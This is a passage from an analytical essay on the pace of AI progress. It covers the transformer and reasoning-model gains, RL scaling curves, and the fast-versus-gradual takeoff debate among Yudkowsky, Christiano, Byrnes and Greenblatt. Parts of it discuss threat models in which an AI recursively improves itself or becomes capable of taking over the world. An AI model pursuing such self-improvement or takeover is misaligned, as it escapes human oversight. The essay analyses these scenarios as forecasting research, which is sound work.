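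Gundlach and colleagues measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. Most earlier work treated f as fixed, but they allowed it to vary with C.

The first experiments reversed the refinements in a small modern transformer one at a time. Most had a gain of less than 2x. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from switching from an LSTM, gave 21.7x, but the measured total was only 7.9x. Multiplying separate estimates exaggerates progress because the refinements' effects partly overlap.

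A 7.9-fold gain is much smaller than the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a doubling every eight or nine months. Adding rough published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test brings their small-scale total to about 76-fold, but the estimate from Ho and colleagues is still 290 times larger.

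Scale explains most of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. At 2023 levels of computation the gain is 352 times, even for an early transformer with a poor balance between model size and training data.

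Dividing computation better between model size and training data was the other large source of progress. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra computation into larger models. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The correction matters little for small models and more for large ones.

| Source of the gain at 2023 budgets | Reduction in computation | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
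|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The product is about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Some of the difference may come from improvements that Gundlach and colleagues missed. Ho and colleagues' estimate may also be too high. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for a bias in the historical data could reduce it by about a factor of ten.

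Nobody had a 352-fold gain in 2017, although the table seems to show that one breakthrough mattered far more than everything after it. Each tenfold increase in computation roughly doubles a transformer's advantage over an LSTM. The computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, and at that pace the advantage grows by about 63% a year, or about 19-fold over six years. Developers had to build much larger models to get these savings, just as oil companies had to build larger cracking units.

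This makes it hard to separate J, the jump, from g, the rate of progress afterwards. The size of the transformer's jump depends on the scale at which it is measured, and part of the later rate comes from the same invention. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on what the models are compared with. One example is a series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts, a feature that uses only part of the network for each word. The series improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays constant at twofold, so by that measure it doesn't improve.

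A cheap test may give little indication of how well a method like this works at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods could even perform worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. The first working version of such a method would look like a failure until somebody paid for a larger test.

The 352 figure is much less certain than the basic finding that the advantage grows. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so estimating the advantage at 2023 budgets requires a very long extrapolation. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the estimate a lot, and few researchers have tried to find the best way to train large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. They cite Patel and Han's September 2026 piece *Pretraining progress is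 mostly coming from data*, which suggests a different account of recent years.

### The jump from reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which people usually consider the first reasoning models. To make a reasoning model, developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text (pre-training). They then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question.

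A single test is a poor measure of how AI performance rose after an advance, because models reach the top score on a typical test within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that avoids this problem by combining nearly 40 tests. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the AI models together, so two AI models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

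The record was 130.0 in June 2024. In September o1-mini raised it to 136.6, and two years later Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. By this simple count, the record rose about 7 points when the new method arrived and about 30 points afterwards.

Some of those 7 points would probably have come anyway. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data up to the start of September 2026. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The non-reasoning line was rising by about 6.4 points a year, so the jump equalled roughly nine months of progress at that rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

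The reasoning line rises by about 14 points a year. If the older line had continued, it would have reached about 145 by September 2026, about 22 points below GPT-6 Astra. The jump accounts for 22% of that difference and the faster rate for 71%. The rest is how far GPT-6 Astra lies above the reasoning line. The faster rate took about seven months to add as much as the jump.

These shares depend on which model counts as the first working version. The score for o1-mini has a 90% interval of about 5 points, as wide as the jump. The full o1, released three months later, scored 142.7, which was 8 points above the older line, or 1.3 years ahead of it. Even if all 8 points count as part of the jump, most of the difference by 2026 came later.

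Comparing two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek isolates the jump better, because DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later, a gain of 6.6 points. This probably understates the effect of reasoning training, since DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate that the RL stage cost only about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a model.

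Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the jump by estimating how much more pre-training computation GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's scores. The central estimate on three science and mathematics tests was about ten times as much, with individual estimates for Claude ranging from 1 to 100 times. Training budgets were then growing about fourfold a year. Combined with either estimate of algorithmic progress, that growth rate makes a tenfold gain equal to roughly a year of ordinary progress, close to the nine months from the index.

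About half of the tenfold gain, however, came from letting the model think for longer, which raises the cost of every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced ten to twenty times as much text when it used extended thinking. The gain also varied by task. Reasoning helped a great deal in competition mathematics but barely at all in creative writing or in guessing where someone took a photograph. About 10% of the tests Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

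### How the baseline changes the speed-up

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how much progress accelerated. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In a later analysis, it estimated growth at 14 points a year, compared with 6 before, which is more than twice as fast.

| Earlier period | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
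|---|---|---|---|
| All record models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1.9 times |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 times |
| Record from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3 | 14 | Nearly 5 times |

The last row is a crude estimate because it uses only the two end points, but it shows how much the starting date matters. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the line Epoch AI fitted to the non-reasoning models, so measuring from GPT-4 makes later progress look slow. Starting in 2021 includes the rapid rise to GPT-4, which makes the earlier period look faster. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

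GPT-4 raised the record by about as much as o1-mini did. In the longer dataset, it scored 7.2 points above GPT-3.5, the previous record holder. The record rose by less than 2 points over the next 13 months, compared with nearly 14 points in the 13 months after o1-mini. If the early scores are roughly right, two advances of similar size were followed by very different rates of progress.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 was mainly a larger version of an existing kind of model, so it used up gains that developers already knew how to get, whereas reasoning models were near the start of a new learning curve. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made this argument in January 2025, writing that companies were spending so little on the RL stage that they could improve their models quickly just by spending more. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two cases.

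The ratios also depend on a point meaning the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index with IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 doesn't really represent the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100. A different statistical model could stretch the upper part of the scale and change every ratio in the table.

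### A sudden break or a gradual bend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the acceleration depended on the index by examining three other measures: METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and a score based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in machine learning.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve using only the data before a cut-off, predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts for the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and the mathematics score. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

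A single straight line fit the WeirdML scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, unlike in the conditions companies have recently trained them for. The acceleration may therefore be smaller on tasks that companies don't target. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real change.

Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the other three measures almost as well as the two lines did. The data are therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that there was a break in September 2024. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which accompanies the December 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues behind the index, similarly notes that their method for detecting an acceleration looks for a single break, whereas a real acceleration might be more continuous.

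### How gains from reinforcement learning scale

The speed of the improvement period depends partly on how much extra RL training helps. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted a saturating curve to the share of unseen problems that a model solved:

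R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the computation used for RL, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the computation at which a model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose B is 2, which is close to one estimate. Doubling the computation from C_mid then takes a model from 50% to 80% of its eventual gain, and doubling it again takes the model to 94%. After that, even a very large increase in computation adds little.

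Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Over that range, RL training was about as predictable as pre-training, which had followed known scaling laws for years.

Changes to the model and its training could raise the ceiling, however. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and training on larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A larger model did better than a smaller one with a sixth of the RL computation. Several of these choices looked worse at first, so researchers who compared them only in short runs would have rejected them.

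Successive S-curves can keep AI improving, as they do in other fields. Each training recipe's gains flatten, but engineers can start a new curve by changing the recipe. Khatri and colleagues' best recipe consisted entirely of methods that other researchers had already published. Removing any one of them barely changed the performance ceiling and mainly made training less efficient. Enos found the same kind of gain in oil refineries, where many small changes added up.

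The formula also applies to only one model trained on one set of problems, so it doesn't imply a ceiling on what RL can achieve with harder problems or better models.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only very late, after most training runs have ended. Before then, a simpler formula fits about as well:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of computation and b sets the slope, so each doubling of computation adds the same amount and there is no ceiling. Both formulas fitted the early data almost perfectly. In mathematics, their predictions were very reliable up to about twice the computation covered by those data, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' longest test also covered a doubling. These results are good evidence about the next doubling of RL computation, but companies were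 planning to increase it by a factor of hundreds.

### The forecast of a slowdown

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that the easy gains from scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) would end once RL used a large share of companies' training computation. OpenAI had used ten times as much computation to train o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier. Companies could keep making such increases while RL's share was small. After that, RL could grow only as fast as total training computation, about fourfold a year.

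Epoch used DeepSeek-R1 as a rough guide to o1 and estimated that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of about 170, or a little over two tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase takes three to five months, RL would catch up in seven to eleven months. The starting point is uncertain, since Epoch's figure was about 20% of the computation for pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage of R1-Zero, a closely related model, at 3.75%. Starting from the lower figure would delay the slowdown by two to four months.

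Either way, growth in RL computation should have slowed between about the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well, but progress on the index didn't. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 16.4 points a year from then to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026 that still stood in mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. At that point, growth since December had been only about 11 points a year, which might have looked like the start of the slowdown. GPT-6 Astra then put the record back above the line. Ruling out a modest slowdown will take a few more records, which arrive every few months.

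The result doesn't show whether the forecast about computation was right, because the companies rarely publish how much computation they use for RL. Its growth may have slowed as predicted while better recipes, data or pre-training compensated. Epoch had allowed for this, noting that innovations in data or algorithms might already have caused most of the progress. Companies may also have kept increasing RL computation faster than Epoch expected.

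The length of training runs may soon become another limit. Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach nine months around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so growth may slow unless companies add chips faster.

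### Faster growth in time horizons

METR's time horizons also grew faster after 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period from 2019, or about 17-fold growth a year instead of 3.6-fold. The longer period includes the fast years, so the change from the early rate was even larger than this comparison suggests. Epoch's single-break analysis found a much smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024, which again shows that the result depends on the period chosen.

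In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at around four months. This is still faster than the long-run rate, but it would mean growth of about eightfold a year, half METR's January estimate.

According to the website Globaia, the longest horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. METR's chart therefore can't show whether the fast growth continued through the summer of 2026, when the forecast slowdown should have appeared.

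### Separating the causes

A new method, more spending, better data and AI's own help with research could all have sped up progress after 2024. The evidence for the new method is strongest for the initial jump in performance. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 for a small fraction of what leading companies spent on pre-training, so extra spending can't explain most of that gain. Epoch's other comparisons of models before and after reasoning training support this conclusion.

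The faster rate afterwards is harder to explain. Epoch points out that within the same few months, companies used more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and developers devoted more computation to each answer. Because these changes happened together, a single time series can't separate their effects.

However, Epoch's own scores show that non-reasoning models also sped up, apparently before o1. Their record score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, ending with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, not far below the rate for reasoning models.

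Some of this may be noise, since the scores have wide margins of error and GPT-4 scored unusually high for its date. Developers may also have trained later non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, as Epoch suspects xAI did with Grok 3. But such training can't easily explain the gains of spring and summer 2024. If those gains are real, something besides reasoning was already speeding up progress, and comparing the two groups overstates the new method's effect.

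Higher spending on training isn't a complete explanation either. Total training computation was growing about fourfold a year both before the acceleration and in mid-2025, so its growth rate didn't double when the index's did. But companies changed how they divided the money, moving it towards RL and longer answers, where a dollar bought more improvement. Spending and the new method therefore worked together, just as larger training budgets increased the transformer's advantage.

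Progress sped up most clearly in mathematics and programming, and not detectably on WeirdML. This pattern is consistent with RL causing the speedup, because RL works best where a computer can check the answer. But companies also collected more data for mathematics and programming, so better data could explain much the same pattern. To separate the effects of RL and data, researchers would have to train the same model on the same problems with and without RL, using several amounts of compute. Khatri and colleagues varied the RL recipe in this way, but not the training data or the pre-training.

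If AI's help with research were the main cause, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. Instead, the reasoning models' scores have followed a nearly straight line for two years. This is only weak evidence against a large effect so far, because growing help from AI could have offset increasingly hard research problems. Newer evidence points to a larger effect. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also said that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

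## Whether a new AI method would improve faster than past technologies

The AI methods covered so far took years to improve. Transformers gained most of their advantage as companies built larger models, and reasoning models were still setting records two years after o1. But some researchers expect a future method to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years, or even days. Others expect years of visible progress, in which weaker versions of the method attract money and customers first.

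Both sides accept that software is easier to change than an oil refinery. They disagree mainly about how much work remains once a new method becomes useful, and whether any of that work is slow.

### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky thinks a few key insights could produce most of the gain. His main evidence is that natural selection turned chimpanzee-like ancestors into humans with relatively few genetic changes. Early humans evolved to make hand axes, carry water and outwit one another, yet people with the same kind of brain later designed nuclear power plants. He concludes that a small design change can add a huge range of abilities, and that AI developers could come across such a change.

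An AI would also be much easier to enlarge than a brain. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2021 debate with Christiano, developers combine perception, memory and reflection into a working general AI. They then make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. It then has more brainpower than people put into designing it, which it can use to design a better AI. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last but keeps growing if each is 1.001 times the size.

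Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. Features that nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, and the ability to do science was a side effect of selection for other things. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they should build weak forms of general intelligence early, even if these are slow or expensive. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise more smoothly than usefulness did in human evolution.

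Yudkowsky answered that a different aim doesn't guarantee a smooth path. Christiano's view requires developers to find an AI general enough to transform the economy years before anyone finds one general enough to take over AI research. Yudkowsky said nobody had given him a concrete description of such a system.

Human evolution is weak evidence about how many years a new AI method would take to improve. It suggests that the change in design was small, but natural selection took millions of years to make it, and a small change can still be hard to find.

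### Byrnes's brain-like method

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most detailed recent case for a very fast rise. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doesn't believe language models will ever reach superintelligence, even with tools and reinforcement learning. In a June 2026 note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he clarified that they might keep improving at some things, as chess programs do, but would stay bad at other things that matter. He expects a different method to take over, probably in 5 to 25 years.

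Byrnes argues that this method must have a fairly simple core, because the human brain does. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome. People use basically the same brain design to farm, write software and run companies. A person can improve rapidly at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes thinks a single AI design could learn new jobs in the same way, without a separate research project for each one.

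His estimates are far below what people usually assume for language models.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train a human-level AI | Roughly what one gaming graphics chip can supply | 1,000 times less than for a leading language model in 2022 |
| Research needed to go from clearly relevant to superintelligent | 0–30 person-years | Millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario |
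| Time for the same step | 0–2 years | |
| Training from scratch to adult human level | About two weeks | Decades for a person |

These are guesses based on theories about the brain, since nobody has built such a system. The training time, for example, is based on the assumption that an AI could learn at least a hundred times faster than a person. Learning a hundred times faster would cut 20 years to about ten weeks, and cutting it to two weeks would require learning about 500 times faster.

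Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't put much weight on AI improving itself. He thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be excellent at nearly everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short process.

Byrnes's 0–2 years also start much later than the breakthrough, once the method is clearly relevant to general AI, for example because it does intellectual work that language models can't. He expects most of the research to come before then, while the method gets little attention because language models are already so useful. The first working demonstration might be many years old by that time. His scenario could therefore include a long period of improvement that few people notice before the very short, widely noticed one.

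Transatlantic aircraft also followed this pattern, but anyone could have measured their speed and range as they improved. Byrnes's method might have no equivalent measure, because nobody knows which abilities of an early brain-like AI would predict its later ones.

### Why a weaker version might come first

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought AI progress would come from many small innovations by many groups, so no single insight would put one team far ahead. He also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano later became the main defender of gradual progress, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

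The history of language models fits neither picture well. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes most of the reduction in computation to a few innovations that help more as models grow. This counts against Hanson's view that progress comes from many small steps, but those innovations needed years of growing budgets to produce large reductions.

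Christiano argues that investment will smooth progress even if insights matter. Suppose a company could raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that could only transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Competition should therefore use up the easy gains before anyone reaches the most dangerous level. In the 2021 debate, he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and that this could reach trillions. He expected large leaps mainly in areas where few people had been trying.

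Yudkowsky doubts that an AI that is almost good enough would earn almost as much as one that is good enough. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. Regulations could also keep an early AI from earning much, and he expects research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale.

Investors have since put huge sums into AI, as Christiano expected. This is some evidence for his view over Yudkowsky's, which gave no particular reason to expect it. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who accepts that language models attract money but thinks a later method could overtake them without much investment.

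### Objections to the brain-like scenario

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote a detailed reply to Byrnes. He expects the first useful version of a new method to be inefficient and to run on a very large cluster of processors. He thinks somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers might also combine an early version with language models, which would spread its effects over a longer period.

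Greenblatt also argues that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to improve. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to reach that design.

Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some obstacle took a long time to overcome. If copying, speed and extra processors are easy gains, developers may well use them before AI reaches human level, but then something else must be keeping it below that level. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would prevent superintelligence throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments on a method that could already do impressive things. Greenblatt suggests low efficiency. If early versions need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, improving their efficiency could take a long time, and so could manufacturing enough chips to compensate.

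Another commenter proposed that the brain might depend on about twenty innovations. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so an AI with only some of the twenty should already do something, though it might be extremely expensive to run or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that such an AI wouldn't seem impressive beside existing language models until it was nearly complete. A third commenter added that the order of discovery matters. Engineers developed the steam engine through simpler machines that worked, but somebody copying a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

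Go provides evidence for both sides. AI took many years to go from weak amateur play to beating the best professionals. But once the method was mature and had sufficient hardware, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run.

Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times more computation, if developers choose a suitable model for each amount of computation. Training computation has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that pace the increase would take two and a half to four years. He expects AI that already matches top human experts to gain less from each increase in computation. With those smaller gains, the same improvement would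 take nearly 40,000 times more computation.

Byrnes later looked at whether language models had needed a long series of improvements after their main breakthrough in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have produced perhaps a tenfold saving in eight years, or about 30% a year. He takes this as weak support for the view that developers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware.

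One of Byrnes's own examples makes the later improvements look more important. Nanochat, a small language model, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. He suggests this 600-fold saving might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the training more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. On these figures, improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost a hundredfold in seven years.

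He argues that a brain-like method wouldn't depend on carefully chosen training data, which would remove the 8-fold part and leave a factor of 12.5. Cheap training runs would also let researchers find improvements faster. Both points depend on his view of how the method would work, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

### Overhang after a pause

A new AI method might improve quickly because the hardware it needs already exists. Researchers use the term "overhang" for a stock of unused inputs that a new method, or the end of a pause, could suddenly put to use.

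The idea that AI could catch up quickly after a delay usually comes up as an objection to pausing it. Suppose governments banned progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and AI might jump back to its old trend. Researchers would then have less time to study each level of ability than without a pause.

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts in 2023, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for this pattern. The graphs came from the discontinuity project's 21 case studies and from a database with 135 entries, most of which recorded cost and production. He wanted cases with a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, and then rapid catch-up growth due to better inputs.

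Heninger found only one partial example, the land speed record. The Second World War diverted industry from racing cars, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. Jet cars then set records from 1963 to 1965, but these didn't quite reach the pre-war trend. Heninger adds that few people were trying to break this record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have built a jet car earlier and made the rise more gradual.

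A reader suggested the American navy, which built many aircraft carriers after a treaty had limited warships between the world wars. Heninger found no naval data for the period accurate to within a factor of two. He also thought the size of a navy depends more on the international situation than on technology.

He suggests three reasons why overhang might be rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists paused experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause, and the rules are still tighter than before it.
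- A ban discourages investors and skilled workers, who may not come back quickly.
- A ban reduces demand for the inputs, so they improve more slowly. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major buyer of advanced chips.

Nuclear power is an example of how little catch-up people expect in other technologies. Supporters hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If costs had kept falling as they did in the 1960s, they would now be a million times lower, but nobody expects a drop that large.

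Critics reply that chips would get cheaper during an AI pause anyway, because other industries would still buy them and manufacturers would still gain experience. This is probably right, but the effect might be modest. According to an Epoch AI figure that Byrnes cites, the computation that a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year, which compounds to 3.7-fold over five years. Training computation growing fourfold a year would increase about a thousandfold in that time, mostly because companies spend more. So the overhang after a pause would depend mainly on whether companies kept building data centres that they weren't allowed to use fully.

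### Overhang from a new method

Heninger deliberately set aside the case that matters most to Byrnes, in which AI progress stalls for technical reasons and a new method then improves rapidly. His search therefore provides little evidence about whether a new method could exploit inputs developed for an older one. The jet car is arguably a better example of such reuse than of a pause, because its builders took an engine that the aircraft industry had spent years developing.

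This kind of overhang can arise without a ban. If a new method first works on a thousandth of the processors in the largest cluster, the cluster's owner could in principle run it on a thousand times as many processors without building anything. Developers without spare hardware would need five years to expand that much if their computing power grew fourfold a year. But if the first useful version already uses the whole cluster, as Greenblatt expects, almost no overhang remains.

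Methods that work better at large scale complicate this argument. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, they could support the case either for or against rapid self-improvement in software, depending on the rest of the model. Because large clusters already exist, developers could at least find out quickly what such a method can do.

### Which parts of the process software shortens

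In industry, the time between versions of a technology includes time spent designing, building, testing and installing the new one. The features that distinguish AI from past technologies speed up only some of this work.

| Feature of AI | What it shortens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can copy software at once | Manufacturing each unit and spreading improvements | Finding chips to run the copies, and persuading people to use them |
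| Small experiments are quick | Early rounds of design and testing | Large training runs, and faults that appear only in them |
| Hardware already exists | Building larger facilities | Making the method run efficiently on them, and later expansion |
| Data already exist | Collecting examples of known tasks | Gaining experience of tasks that have slow feedback |
| Investors are already interested | Waiting for funds | Hiring skilled staff, and any work that money can't speed up |

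AI models can be copied, which removes the most obvious delay in spreading an industrial improvement. After Standard Oil's group developed fluid cracking, refiners still had to build each plant, whereas an AI company can install a better model on all its computers almost immediately. Copying speeds up the spread of an improvement more than it speeds up the search for the next one.

Quick experiments and existing hardware should make the first months especially productive. Byrnes guesses that engineers could make a hastily written training program run 20 times more efficiently, and that a further threefold improvement might still be available many months later. The processors' maximum speed limits these gains, and moving to a larger cluster can undo some of them. In his example, a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%, and the company needs clever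 engineering just to get back to 60%.

Long training runs limit the benefit of faster experiments. As an invented example, suppose a company takes a year to produce each new version, with two months for design, four for small experiments, four for the main training run and two for testing. Making design and experiments ten times faster cuts the cycle to 6.6 months, so the company releases new versions less than twice as often. If the main run also takes only two weeks, as Byrnes expects for his method, the cycle falls to about three months, most of it testing. This is why the length of a training run matters so much to his argument.

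Practice can also be slow when feedback is delayed. AlphaZero could play millions of games of Go because a computer can simulate the game and determine the winner immediately. An AI learning to manage a company may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. A brain-like AI might need fewer examples, as people do, and simulations might supply some of them, but faster chips wouldn't shorten the wait for real customers to react.

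Deployment is slow for different reasons. Yudkowsky points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would barely shorten a process taken up mostly by trials and approval. He concludes that AI might become extremely dangerous before it has much effect on the economy. Byrnes doubts that developers would deploy a brain-like AI before it reached superintelligence. Because training would be cheap, they would be under little pressure to earn revenue, and their engineers could spend their time improving the system instead of deploying it.

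But an AI that skips deployment would lose what Rosenberg called learning by using. If users' problems are an important source of improvement, an AI that stays in the laboratory will improve more slowly than Byrnes expects.

### Observations that would favour each side

If a small group demonstrated a method that beat language models at valuable intellectual work using only a few dozen chips, and adding more chips was enough to keep improving it, that would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view. Greenblatt's view would be much more plausible if the first version needed one of the largest clusters and improved existing systems only slightly.

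Researchers could also measure how much the method improved after its first demonstration by training the first version and a later one with the same amount of computation. A large gap that came from dozens of separate changes would suggest a long improvement period. If the two versions performed almost equally, most of the progress would have come from the original idea and from extra hardware.

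Progress in language models can also test Byrnes's starting assumption that there are things they will never do, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If a language model did this, he would be wrong about their limits and his case for a different method would be much weaker. If their test scores kept rising while they still failed at such projects, his view would gain support.

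Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If this prediction failed, a fast takeoff would already be under way by the time anyone could tell. In 2021 he made a prediction about programming that was easier to check. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to greatly speed up programming well before the most powerful AI arrived. The gradual rise in METR's time horizons since then fits this expectation. But Byrnes could accept all of this, because he expects the sudden change to come from a method that isn't a language model. Research on such methods would provide better early evidence, especially tests of how much they improve with ten or a hundred times more computation.

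## How takeoff models represent the improvement period

The main quantitative models of AI takeoff leave out new methods like the one Byrnes expects. They start from the recent pace of AI progress and calculate how it would change as AI does more of the research. This corresponds to J = 0 in the earlier equation, so the result depends on how g changes and when growth stops.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

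Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, treats takeoff as a distance and a speed. The distance is the 10,000-fold increase in effective compute that he expects it will take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows.

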